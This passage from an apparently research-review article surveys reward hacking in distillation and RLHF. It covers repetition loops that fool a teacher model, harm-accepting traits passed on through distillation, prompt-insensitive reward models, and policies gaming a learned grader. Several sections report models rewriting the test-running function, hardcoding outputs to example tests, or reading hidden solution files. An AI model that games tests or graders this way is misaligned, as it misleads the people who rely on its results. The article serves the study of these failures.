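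A student may end a solution with "I hope it is correct" and then keep repeating that sentence. In one of the paper's examples, the student wrote it 149 times. The teacher would never have written such a passage, but after ten repetitions almost any language model will predict another. The teacher and the student therefore both give the next repetition a high probability, so the score is close to zero and training doesn't correct the behaviour.

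Yu and colleagues call this student-induced teacher hacking. On a fixed set of mathematics problems, the share of the student's responses with such loops rose from 16.8% before training to about 48% afterwards. The researchers also took repeated phrases from real responses and varied the number of repetitions. Sixteen repetitions lowered the KL divergence between student and teacher 63-fold. The teacher became both more similar to the student and more confident.

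They then checked whether the teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, would break out of a loop if it took over. They cut off looping responses 200 tokens after the repetition began and had the teacher write the next 256 tokens. The teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases.

In one pair of models, the 8-billion-parameter teacher averaged 36.6% across nine mathematics tests, while its student, a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, averaged 6.9% both before and after distillation. The student's average response grew from about 13,500 tokens to 22,400, and 65.5% of responses contained no final answer in the required format.

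### Why fresh data worked before

Tiapkin and colleagues found that text from the student prevents teacher hacking, but here it made teacher hacking possible. The two results involve different problems. In the earlier experiment, teacher hacking came from training on the same responses dozens of times, and new responses removed it. The loops arise when the teacher scores text that it would never have generated, and the student produces more such text whenever it generates a response. The loops also appeared within a single epoch, so limiting the number of passes does not prevent them.

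Loops also had little chance to develop in the earlier setting. A summary of at most 128 tokens has room for only a few repetitions, while the mathematics responses ran to tens of thousands of tokens. The T5 students had learned from the oracle's answers before distillation began, whereas the Qwen student was a base model that looped in some of its answers from the start. Teachers also become less reliable as the student's text gets longer. Song and Zheng cite a finding that a teacher taking over a mathematics solution reaches the right answer less often the more of the solution the student has already written.

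In the main experiments, the earlier gold measure used text that the oracle had written, so it could also have missed a few loops. Suppose a student writes loops a fifth of the time and otherwise matches the oracle perfectly. It then gives each of the oracle's responses 80% of the probability that the oracle does, so its KL divergence from the oracle is log(1/0.8), or about 0.22. That would be hard to notice among distances of 17 to 21.

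The initial match between student and teacher seems to have mattered more than the number of prompts. Yu and colleagues also tested Fu and colleagues' teacher and student, whose predictions already overlapped a good deal. With that pair, ordinary on-policy distillation raised the average score from 37.1% to 45.7%. So a well-matched pair did well even when trained on one problem, while a badly matched pair gained nothing from about 17,000. The two pairs also differ in size, earlier training and other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

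### A remedy that keeps the same prompts

Yu and colleagues changed which tokens the student learns from but kept the prompts the same. When trained only on the 60% of tokens where student and teacher agreed most, the badly matched student reached only 7.2% accuracy. Training only on the 20% where they disagreed most raised accuracy to 14.6%, but the student still got stuck in loops, and its average response grew to nearly 30,000 tokens.

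Their full method, TIDE, treats two kinds of disagreement differently. Sometimes the student writes a token that the teacher considers very unlikely. The ordinary score has no lower limit, and the worst 1% of tokens accounted for nearly half of the total update. TIDE replaces the score a with

h(a) = 2(exp(a/2) − 1)

which stays close to a when the disagreement is small but never falls below −2. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.0001, the ordinary score is about −8.5 and the new one is about −1.97.

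At other positions, the teacher's most likely token is one the student almost never writes. For 95.5% of these positions, the chance of sampling that token in four attempts was below 1%. TIDE therefore trains the student directly on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, whether or not the student wrote them.

With both changes, the student's average score rose to 20.3%, its responses shortened to about 7,300 tokens, and only 5.4% of them lacked a final answer. Reinforcement learning on correct answers, without a teacher, had reached 16.3%. For the well-matched pair, TIDE improved on ordinary on-policy distillation by just one percentage point.

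The loops don't always show up in accuracy. When the researchers cut the weight on the teacher's preferred tokens to a quarter, accuracy stayed at about 20%, but responses averaged almost 27,000 tokens and formatting errors rose from 706 to 5,510. The evidence comes from two pairs of models and only from mathematics. The method also assumes that the teacher is right where the two models disagree, and it can't correct a mistake they share because it ignores tokens they agree on.

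### An early sighting

This problem was observed before it had a name. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), one of the first papers to distil language models on the student's own text, reported that students, especially small ones, sometimes produced repeated phrases that received high scores from the teacher.

Their method rewarded loops more directly than the one above. Each token received credit for the sum of the scores a from that point to the end of the response. The scores are negative on average, because the student tends to write tokens that it gives a higher probability than the teacher does. For example, if ordinary text scores −0.05 per token, a 200-token response totals −10. If the student instead falls into a loop that scores −0.0004 per token, the total is about −0.08, so the tokens that start the loop receive much more credit than ordinary text would. An empty response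 totals zero, which is higher still, and Gu and colleagues found that students also drifted towards empty responses.

They dealt with the empty responses by averaging the later scores instead of adding them up. To discourage the loops, they sampled each token of the training text from a mixture that gave 20% of the weight to the teacher's probabilities and 80% to the student's, which would sometimes interrupt the student's repetition. According to Song and Zheng, without these safeguards the divergence can still fall while the student quickly learns to produce repetitive, short or meaningless responses.

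### Teacher traits in ordinary science answers

A teacher can also pass on a tendency that has nothing to do with the prompts. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios. One version learned to accept a risk of harm to people when that helped it reach a goal, and the other learned to avoid the risk. On ManagerBench, a test in which a model must choose between an operational goal and human safety, the harm-accepting version avoided harm in 24.9% of cases and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. They scored almost the same on a general knowledge test, at 74.0% and 74.5%.

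Both teachers, and the original model, then answered the same science and technology questions. The researchers kept only questions that all the teachers had answered correctly at least once, and only correct answers, so the data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. They then trained students built on different base models, each on the answers of a single teacher. The harm avoidance of two of these students, in per cent, was as follows:

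| Student and source of the text | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, teacher's answers | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, teacher's answers | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, student's own answers | 28.4 | 35.5 | 35.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, student's own answers | 33.4 | 39.5 | 42.5 |

The choice of teacher shifted harm avoidance by nearly 28 points in one student and more than 23 in the other, though neither student had trained on questions about harm. The lower rows show results from on-policy distillation, where the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it. The gaps there are smaller but still statistically significant. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the difference came from the harm-accepting teacher.

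The effect did not appear everywhere. Teachers built from a Mistral model passed on their tendencies more weakly, and the Granite student behaved almost the same whichever of these teachers it learned from. On two tests of whether students refuse harmful requests, the teacher's version made no consistent difference. Students of the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher also became less willing to take useful actions that endangered only property, so they had traded some usefulness for caution rather than simply become safer.

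This differs from gaming as defined earlier, since most of the students did get better at the science questions. They also picked up a systematic feature of the teacher along with the skill. Tang and Yen did not vary the number of questions, so their experiment can't show whether more questions would weaken the effect. But testing the students on unseen science questions would have revealed only the improvement, and filtering out wrong answers did not remove the trait.

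The students picked up part of the trait from a small number of word choices. The two teachers would have picked different next tokens at about 2% of positions, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of training shrank the gap between the students from 27.7 points to 19.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not shrink it. Having another model rewrite the answers changed the size of the gap but never closed it.

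Later safety training did not close the gap either. Fine-tuning on safe answers cut harm avoidance below 8% in every student tested. Preference training with DPO raised harm avoidance in all of them, but the teacher still made a difference. After DPO, the Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 39.3% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the student of the original teacher. For Granite, the figures were 65.5% and 72.5%.

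## Reward models tested on unfamiliar prompts

Using a wider range of prompts could help more in RLHF than it did in distillation, because new ratings can correct some of the reward model's errors. Most experiments on this subject measure how often a reward model picks the better of two answers to an unfamiliar prompt, but few check whether a policy can still game the reward model.

To fit the earlier formula for raters' choices, reward models usually minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes its name from two statisticians who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952:

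loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If the two scores are equal, the comparison adds 0.69 to the total being averaged. It adds 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore widens the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, using any features that distinguish them in the training data.

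### From one preference dataset to another

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, either helpfulness or harmlessness. There were three datasets for each aim. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model picked the preferred answer after training on each helpfulness dataset's own labels. Guessing would give 50%.

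| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

The HelpSteer3 model drops from 79.3% on its own test set to 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. Part of this drop occurs because Anthropic Helpful is harder to predict. Even a model trained on it reaches only 72.6%. The 11.6-point gap between the two models on Anthropic Helpful is a fairer measure of the drop caused by unfamiliar data. This gap averaged 5.2 points across all six datasets and two families of models.

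That average hides a large difference between the two subjects, with a drop of about 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. When tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, models trained on either of the other two harmlessness datasets scored 3 to 7 points higher than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, so matching the training data to the test data is evidently not always best.

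The datasets differ in answer length and labeling as well as in their prompts. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred answers 389, compared with 162 and 56 for Anthropic Helpful. Several human annotators graded each HelpSteer3 comparison, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences. If two groups of raters disagree about what makes an answer helpful, adding the second group's prompts to the training data won't help without its labels.

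The researchers were mainly interested in reward models trained on a weaker model's labels, which might be needed when people can no longer judge the answers themselves. These "student" models fell 6.4 points short of a model trained on the test dataset's own labels. The researchers then added a penalty for moving the student's internal activations away from those of the original pretrained model, on the theory that narrow training damages features that are useful elsewhere. This reduced the shortfall to 5.5 points. Models trained on the original labels instead of the weak model's still fell 5.2 points short, so the penalty removed most of the extra error due to weak labels. The penalty failed in some cases. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, while the weak model that labeled its training data scored 59.4%.

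### Scores that barely depend on the prompt

The Bradley–Terry loss itself may be one reason reward models transfer poorly. A dataset rarely contains the same two answers under two different prompts, so a reward model can lower the loss by learning what preferred answers tend to look like and ignoring the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues tested this on a publicly available reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025). They took pairs of answers from its training data, replaced the prompts with others chosen at random, and scored the answers again. The differences between the paired answers' scores stayed centred on their original values.

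This limits how much a reward model can learn from more prompts. A developer who adds 10,000 prompts with two answers each also adds 20,000 answers, and the reward model may learn only from the answers. It would then recognise more styles of good answer without learning which questions each style suits.

Mao and colleagues split the gap between two answers' scores into two parts:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = Δ₁(x, y₁, y₂) + Δ₂(y₁, y₂)

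The prompt-free part, Δ₂, is the preference that the reward model would show if the prompt were unknown. The prompt-related part, Δ₁, is what knowing the prompt adds. To find Δ₂, the researchers require that Δ₁ favours neither answer on average:

average over prompts of σ(gap − Δ₂) = 1/2

The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce these two answers. The condition, derived from information theory, keeps the prompt-related preference as informative as possible while making it independent of the prompt-free one. The left side falls steadily as Δ₂ rises, so a simple search finds the right value without training another model.

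Suppose a reward model scores the same two answers under three equally likely prompts, and the first answer's score is higher by 3, 2 and 1. The prompt-free part of the gap, Δ₂, is the average, 2, which leaves prompt-related parts of +1, 0 and −1. Under the third prompt, the prompt-related part favours the second answer, but the reward model still scores the first one higher because the prompt-free part is larger.

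The researchers used this split to choose training examples. At each step, they computed the prompt-free gap in favour of the preferred answer for each comparison in a batch. They trained on the comparisons where this gap was small or negative and put the rest back for later. If a reward model has already learned to favour long answers, this method postpones comparisons that a long answer won and uses more of those that a short answer won.

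Mao and colleagues first tried their method on a dataset in which the longer answer won 80% of the time. A small reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, rose from 50.6%, no better than guessing, to 55.8%. In a larger test with 300,000 comparisons from a public collection, accuracy rose from 72% to 82% for a Llama model and from 66% to 75% for a Mistral model. A rival method reached 77% and 70%, even though it adds newly constructed pairings of prompts and answers to the data and Mao and colleagues' method adds nothing.

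Another of their experiments tested prompts designed to make the reward model pay attention to the question. For half of the comparisons in a dataset called SHP, the researchers made a copy with the preference reversed and an instruction added to the prompt. If raters had preferred the longer answer, the new prompt asked for the shortest possible response, so the other answer became the right one. RewardBench accuracy was as follows:

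| Training data and method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original comparisons, ordinary training | 52.0 |
| With reversed copies, ordinary training | 46.4 |
| With reversed copies, choosing examples by prompt-free gap | 51.6 |

The additional prompts made ordinary training worse, and the new method only restored performance to about its original level. Mao and colleagues attribute the decline to the copies being easier to learn, because length alone determined their labels. The reward model came to give higher scores to the answers that raters had originally rejected. The copies used only two fixed instructions, so more natural contrasts might work better. The method also assumes that the score is the sum of its two parts, which may not hold for every reward model.

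### A benchmark where the prompt decides

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a benchmark on which a reward model can't do well without using the prompt. They started with questions from public datasets on chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each question, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Given all four answers, another model then wrote a new prompt for each one, so that only that answer fitted. In a set of answers explaining armed robbery, a short, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

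Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, which makes 12 prompts for every four answers. The finished benchmark has 1,097 such sets. Two language models reviewed the material, a third settled their disagreements, and people checked a random 20% of it.

A reward model that ignored the prompt would always rank the four answers in the same order. The top answer would win all three comparisons on its own prompt, the second would win two, the third would win one and the last would win none, so the model would get 6 of the 12 comparisons right. It would pick the best answer for one prompt in four, and paraphrasing the prompt would never change its ranking. The first row below shows these calculated scores, and the other rows show some of the 24 configurations Zhou and Li tested.

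| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Best of four identified (%) | Same ranking under all three wordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt | 50.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to rank all four | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |

The best reward models clearly use the prompt, but they fail to pick the best answer about half the time. Their rankings also often change when only the wording of the request changes. This measure is strict, though, because it counts a change in the order of the three unsuitable answers as a failure. Size doesn't solve the problem, since the 235-billion-parameter model ranked pairs no better than the 8-billion-parameter one and was far less consistent.

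Zhou and Li tested already trained reward models that differ in many ways besides their training prompts, so we can't tell from the scores whether broader training would help. The test prompts also state unusually clearly what style of answer the user wants. A reward model could learn to score answers by such instructions and still overrate a confident but false answer.

### When the wording of answers matters more

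A model trained with DPO ranked 55.4% of RMGAP pairs correctly, compared with 62.7% for a separate reward model from the same family. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. DPO's implied reward comes from the probabilities of the exact tokens in an answer, whereas an ordinary reward model computes its score from an internal representation that reflects meaning. Raising the implied reward of one answer can therefore lower the implied reward of a paraphrase.

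The researchers demonstrated this with prompts asking whether a model agreed with a statement. In the training data, four ways of agreeing were always preferred to four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward model ranked these answers perfectly, even on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the ordinary reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on new ones.

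More prompts with the same eight answers would not have helped, since the implicit models failed just as badly on familiar prompts. Ordinary reward models don't always generalise better, though. When Razin and colleagues trained both kinds on general chat and tested them on mathematics and code, the implicit models did about as well or better.

### The same number of labels on more prompts

One way to test whether variety itself helps is to train several reward models on the same number of labels, spread over few kinds of prompts for some models and many for others. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of prompts, but each new prompt brought 300 new comparisons, so the number of labels grew too.

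The closest experiment is older and trained policies directly instead of reward models. In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared ways of spending a fixed budget of 48,000 labelled answers. Their scores for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, trained to follow the whole ranking of answers to each prompt, were:

| Prompts | Answers to each | Score from a separate reward model |
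|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 2 | 55.16 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 55.89 |
| 12,000 | 4 | 57.50 |

Training on fewer prompts with more answers to each did better, and GPT-4's judgements put the runs in the same order. Tiapkin and colleagues found the opposite for distillation, but the two experiments differ in an important way. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, so the run with 12,000 prompts had 72,000 comparisons to learn from, while the run with 24,000 prompts had only 24,000. The additional answers also came from other language models, which made them more varied. One reward model supplied all the training labels and another supplied the scores, so the experiment can't rule out gaming.

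Some evidence on the other side comes from mathematics, where reward models can score each step of a solution. One widely used dataset has 800,000 labelled steps but covers only 12,000 problems. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) concludes that the diversity of problems matters more for these models than the number of labelled steps.

Other remedies may also need new kinds of prompts to work. *reWordBench* (2025) describes a reward model trained to give similar scores to paraphrases. The training data consisted of open-ended conversations, and the benefits did not extend to safety questions, presumably because the data had no explicit examples of them.

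Simply collecting more data of the same kind has a modest effect. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons. They also tried a version that had to keep its ability to generate text while learning to score it, which is another way of protecting pretrained features. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

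| Training | Familiar test data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 comparisons, ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 comparisons, ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 40,000 comparisons, text generation preserved | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

Training on ten times as much data added two or three points on each test. On the two unfamiliar test sets, changing the training method helped more than adding the other 360,000 comparisons.

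Varying the answers in the training data can also help more than adding examples. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes a decoder that links answers to prompts. The decoder was better at telling original answers from rewrites after training on 20,000 examples with restyled answers than after training on 80,000 plain examples. However, it stayed close to chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, so matching an answer to its question is not enough to judge the answer's quality.

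### Accuracy is not resistance to gaming

Nearly all of these results measure accuracy on pairs of existing answers. A policy under training searches for answers with high scores, and it may find some that no test set contains. Suppose a reward model ranks ordinary answers perfectly but gives a very high score to one kind of bad answer, which the starting model writes once in 10,000 attempts. A test set of 2,000 pairs has about a 67% chance of containing no such answer, and even if it contains one, the measured accuracy hardly changes. But best-of-n selection with n = 10,000 has a 63% chance of generating at least one such answer, which it would then select. With n = 60,000, the chance is 99.8%.

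Answers that game a reward model tend to be unusual. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares the internal representations of answers written before and after reinforcement learning. The answers that GPT-4 identified as gaming the reward model formed a group far from both the original answers and the normal ones written after training. A held-out set of ordinary answers would contain few from that group, no matter how varied its prompts were.

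Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of an error. A bad answer that scores 0.01 too high counts the same as one that scores 10 too high, though a policy can gain much more reward from the second. Razin and colleagues note that the margin also matters when the ranking is correct, because reinforcement learning works better when the reward model scores good answers well above bad ones.

Some studies have also used the reward model to select answers. Le and colleagues had Llama reward models, trained on a weaker model's labels, choose among four answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The one trained on UltraFeedback found the best answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the one trained on HelpSteer3, so the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data carried over to selection. Mao and colleagues used their reward models to choose the best of 32 answers. A judge that corrects for length preferred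 the chosen answer to a reference answer 44.7% of the time, compared with 35.8% for ordinarily trained reward models. Choosing among 4 or 32 answers is weak optimisation compared with choosing among thousands, as Gao and colleagues did.

In the more demanding test, Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 20,000 comparisons, optimised against them with both best-of-n and PPO, and tracked how a larger gold model scored the outputs. Preserving the reward models' ability to generate text reduced gaming under both methods. It also made the reward models more accurate on unfamiliar data, but both improvements came from changing the training method while keeping the same prompts and labels.

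## Adding millions of prompts to reinforcement learning

A developer can give the policy new prompts without collecting new ratings for the supervisor. ByteDance tried this with millions of prompts. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the new prompts did not improve overall performance, and that much of the apparent success on them was gaming.

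### Five million new prompts and no gain

The researchers started with one million prompts from public sources and human annotators. They added about five million more on mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing, mostly from open-source collections. (The paper's text gives five million, while a figure caption gives six million, which may be the total.) They then trained a policy with PPO. Its overall test score peaked near step 3,500 and then declined.

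The table compares test scores for a policy with about 25 billion parameters. The last column comes from a later run that used a tenth of the new prompts and trained on coding and mathematics first.

| Skill | Old prompts only | Old and all new prompts | Old and selected new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50.9 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| Science and mathematics | 48.8 | 49.3 | 50.4 |
| Logical reasoning | 26.4 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
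| Instruction following | 35.1 | 34.8 | 36.1 |
| Knowledge | 36.1 | 37.0 | 36.6 |
| Tasks unlike the training data | 40.5 | 39.0 | 43.6 |
| Overall | 37.7 | 37.7 | 38.8 |

Adding all the new prompts left the overall score unchanged. If they had made the policy more broadly capable, the score on tasks unlike the training data should have risen most, but it fell by 1.5 points. Differences this small may be noise. The new prompts also covered subjects the old ones already included, so the experiment increased the number of prompts more clearly than their breadth.

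### Answers that outscored the reference

For most tasks, the supervisor was a learned grader that compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and gave a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. In mathematics and logic, the reference was the true answer. Creative writing has no true answer, so the researchers sampled several responses from the model as it was before reinforcement learning and used a Bradley–Terry reward model to pick the best one as the reference.

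The policy scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, which nominally means it beat the reference on them. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that a substantial portion of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference. The policy had learned to include certain syntactic patterns that raised the score without improving the answer. This gaming was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

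The evidence of gaming comes from the manual inspection, but Shen and colleagues don't say how many answers were gamed. The 90% figure doesn't by itself show gaming, because a policy should beat the model it started from if training works. They also show the distribution of scores only for the new prompts, so the old prompts might have been just as easy to game. If so, the new prompts didn't help, but they weren't unusually harmful either.

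### Keeping the lowest-scoring tenth

Shen and colleagues responded by discarding most of the new prompts. Their selection method, Pre-PPO, ranks prompts by the grader's score and keeps the lowest-scoring 10%, or about half a million. It first normalises the scores within each subject, because scores are higher in some subjects. They added the selected prompts to the original million and retrained the model.

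They also changed the order of training. The policy trained first on coding prompts alone, then on coding and mathematics, and finally on the full mixture. Coding came first because unit tests, which run a program and check its output, are harder to game than a learned grader.

Together, the two changes raised the 25-billion-parameter model's overall score from 37.7 to 38.8, and from 23.9 to 25.1 on a harder version of the test. A 150-billion-parameter model improved from 49.7 to 50.8 and from 34.0 to 35.4 on the two tests, even though the researchers had selected its prompts using the smaller model's scores. Human evaluators rated the larger model's answers 67.6 overall, compared with 64.4 for the baseline. Most of the gain seems to come from selecting the prompts. On the harder test, selection alone brought the larger model to 35.1, and changing their order added 0.3 points.

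It is less clear that the selection reduced gaming. The smaller model scored no better with the selected prompts than with the old ones for the first 2,000 steps, but its scores then kept rising until step 4,000 while the baseline levelled off. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the selected prompts are harder to game. But they did not report how often the retrained policy gamed the grader, and their main results compare the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any later decline.

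Performance fell when the researchers kept more of the new prompts, whether the lowest-scoring 20% or the lowest-scoring 50%. This rules out the idea that the new prompts were merely unhelpful. But each increase in the number of prompts also added higher-scoring ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of quantity from that of selection. Training on a random 10% of the new prompts would have been a useful control, but the study didn't include one. It also didn't hold the number of prompts fixed while varying their breadth, source or difficulty, whereas Tiapkin and colleagues at least fixed the number of responses in their distillation experiment.

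One follow-up result suggests that a low score is only a rough guide to which prompts are useful. Performance improved slightly when the researchers put the discarded mathematics and logic prompts back. Those prompts had high scores, but the scores were more likely to be deserved because the grader had true answers to check against. The damage apparently came from high-scoring prompts in creative writing and role play, where it had none. If so, a developer would do better to select prompts by how reliable the supervisor is on them rather than by score.

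### Verifiers and learned graders

Shen and colleagues also tracked how long test scores kept improving under each kind of supervisor.

| Supervisor | Typical tasks | How long test scores improved |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, such as a program that runs code | Coding | Throughout training |
| Learned grader with the true answer | Mathematics, logic | To about step 2,800 |
| Learned grader without the true answer | Creative writing, role play | To about step 2,100, then fell |

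This ranking is plausible, but each supervisor scored different tasks, and creative writing might deteriorate sooner than coding under any supervisor. Training policies on the same mathematics problems with each supervisor in turn would be a cleaner test.

The researchers did find that the supervisors reward different things. They sampled five answers to each prompt and measured the largest edit distance between any two, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. The grader without true answers gave very different scores only to answers that looked very different. Verifiers and graders with true answers also gave different scores to nearly identical answers, such as two solutions that differ in one digit. A policy trained with the grader that lacks true answers can therefore gain more from obvious changes in style than from fixing a small mistake.

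Verifiers are robust only if the policy can't interfere with them or guess what they check. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming problems with a loophole that let the model pass without solving the problem, by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. In all ten runs on the standard set of problems, the model came to rely on the loophole.

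Hidden test functions don't remove the risk if the prompt shows example tests. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a policy that had to count the ways to colour a grid. It wrote a program that returned the right number for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that gaming also occurs when programs check whether an answer follows instructions, and reduces it by correcting the reward. Adding coding and mathematics prompts can help because their supervisors tend to be better, but each new test program may add a loophole.

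### Two kinds of difficulty

Shen and colleagues describe their low-scoring prompts as harder for the model and less prone to gaming, but other experiments have found that models game hard tasks more than easy ones.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had five language models play Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. The models could browse files that included the solution and a faulty copy of the game's code. The researchers made Wordle harder by cutting the guesses allowed from six to two, and the Tower of Hanoi harder by raising the number of disks from three to seven. For most models and games, the share of attempts that used the solution file or the fault rose steadily with difficulty.

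These were finished models, so the experiment doesn't show what training on hard tasks would do. Wong and colleagues tested that with three sets of programming problems of equal size, on which the model initially solved 20%, 38% or 49%. Gaming took over in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest. It also started about 70 steps later on the easiest set, and doubling the length of those runs to 800 steps made little difference. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) offers an explanation from similar coding experiments: the policy turns to rewriting tests when it can't earn enough reward by solving problems.

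These findings need not conflict with Shen and colleagues' claim, because the two use "difficult" differently. In the game and coding experiments, a hard task is hard to solve honestly, but the trick works as well on it as on an easy task. Shen and colleagues call a prompt hard when the policy's answers to it score poorly. Such a prompt must be hard both to solve honestly and to game, because a successful trick would have raised the score.

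An invented example shows the difference. Suppose an honest attempt and a trick each have some chance of earning full reward:

| Prompt | Honest attempt succeeds | Trick succeeds | Advantage of the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, reliable trick | 50% | 90% | +40 points |
| Hard problem, reliable trick | 20% | 90% | +70 points |
| Hard problem, unreliable trick | 20% | 10% | −10 points |

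If the problem gets harder while the trick stays reliable, the advantage of gaming rises from 40 points to 70. But a policy that has learned the trick will score about 90% on both prompts where it is reliable, so a filter that selects prompts with low scores will discard both and keep the hard problem on which the trick usually fails.

Roth and colleagues have evidence for the other half of this explanation. In a separate Wordle experiment, they varied how hard the solution file was to find. At the easiest level, the instructions stated its location, and at the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among decoys. Gaming fell as the file became harder to find. Two of the models always read the file when told where it was but never read it at any harder level.

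The two results can therefore both be true, although nobody has measured both kinds of difficulty on the same prompts during training. The explanation also implies that a hard problem with a reliable trick gets a low score too if the policy has not yet discovered the trick when the developer collects the scores. The filter would then keep the prompts on which gaming later earns the most reward.

The order of the prompts also matters. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to look for training orders that would delay gaming, then tested four of them in real training runs on the same programming problems. With these orders, gaming took 96.6% longer on average to reach half of all answers than with four standard orders, even though prompt coverage was the same in every run. Starting with easy problems, which is common practice, led to gaming sooner than many of the alternatives, possibly because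 the hard problems then come together at the end, when correct answers are too rare to compete much with the trick. The delay helps a developer who can stop training early, but it doesn't remove the loophole.

### When many prompts reward the same trick

The earlier flattery example suggested that a trick used on every prompt loses its value when it fails on most of them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this idea in *Wrong the Same Way* with a model of about 100,000 parameters that learned to multiply single digits. The model was small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer.

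For each of 64 multiplication problems, the verifier accepted the right answer and exactly one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, without changing the number of errors the verifier made. Before reinforcement learning, about 12.8% of the answers that the verifier would reward were wrong.

Training reduced the share of accepted wrong answers to 2.5% when every problem had a different one. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share ended at 16.0% on average, ranging from 2% to 56% across ten runs, and true accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.4%. At a larger training step size, the shared wrong answer became more common in all ten runs, while the unshared ones still declined.

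This happens because the same parameters produce the answers to every problem. If the model answers 17 to a problem where the verifier rejects it, training makes 17 less likely there and usually on other problems too. Where the verifier accepts 17, training makes it more likely. As a rough approximation, the combined push on a wrong answer is proportional to

u − V

where V is the share of all the model's answers that the verifier accepts. The other term, u, is the share of the model's uses of this wrong answer that occur on problems where the verifier accepts it, with more weight on problems whose updates strongly affect one another. If the verifier accepts 17 in 70% of the cases where the model uses it, and accepts 50% of answers overall, 17 does better than average and spreads. If the overall acceptance rate later rises to 80%, the same wrong answer starts to lose ground. When Li and colleagues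 gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

This is the clearest support so far for adding prompts on which a known trick fails. It also suggests why millions of prompts might not help. If the syntactic patterns that fooled ByteDance's grader worked on most of the new prompts, training on those prompts would have reinforced the patterns. Shen and colleagues did not measure how many prompts rewarded the same pattern, so this explanation is a guess.

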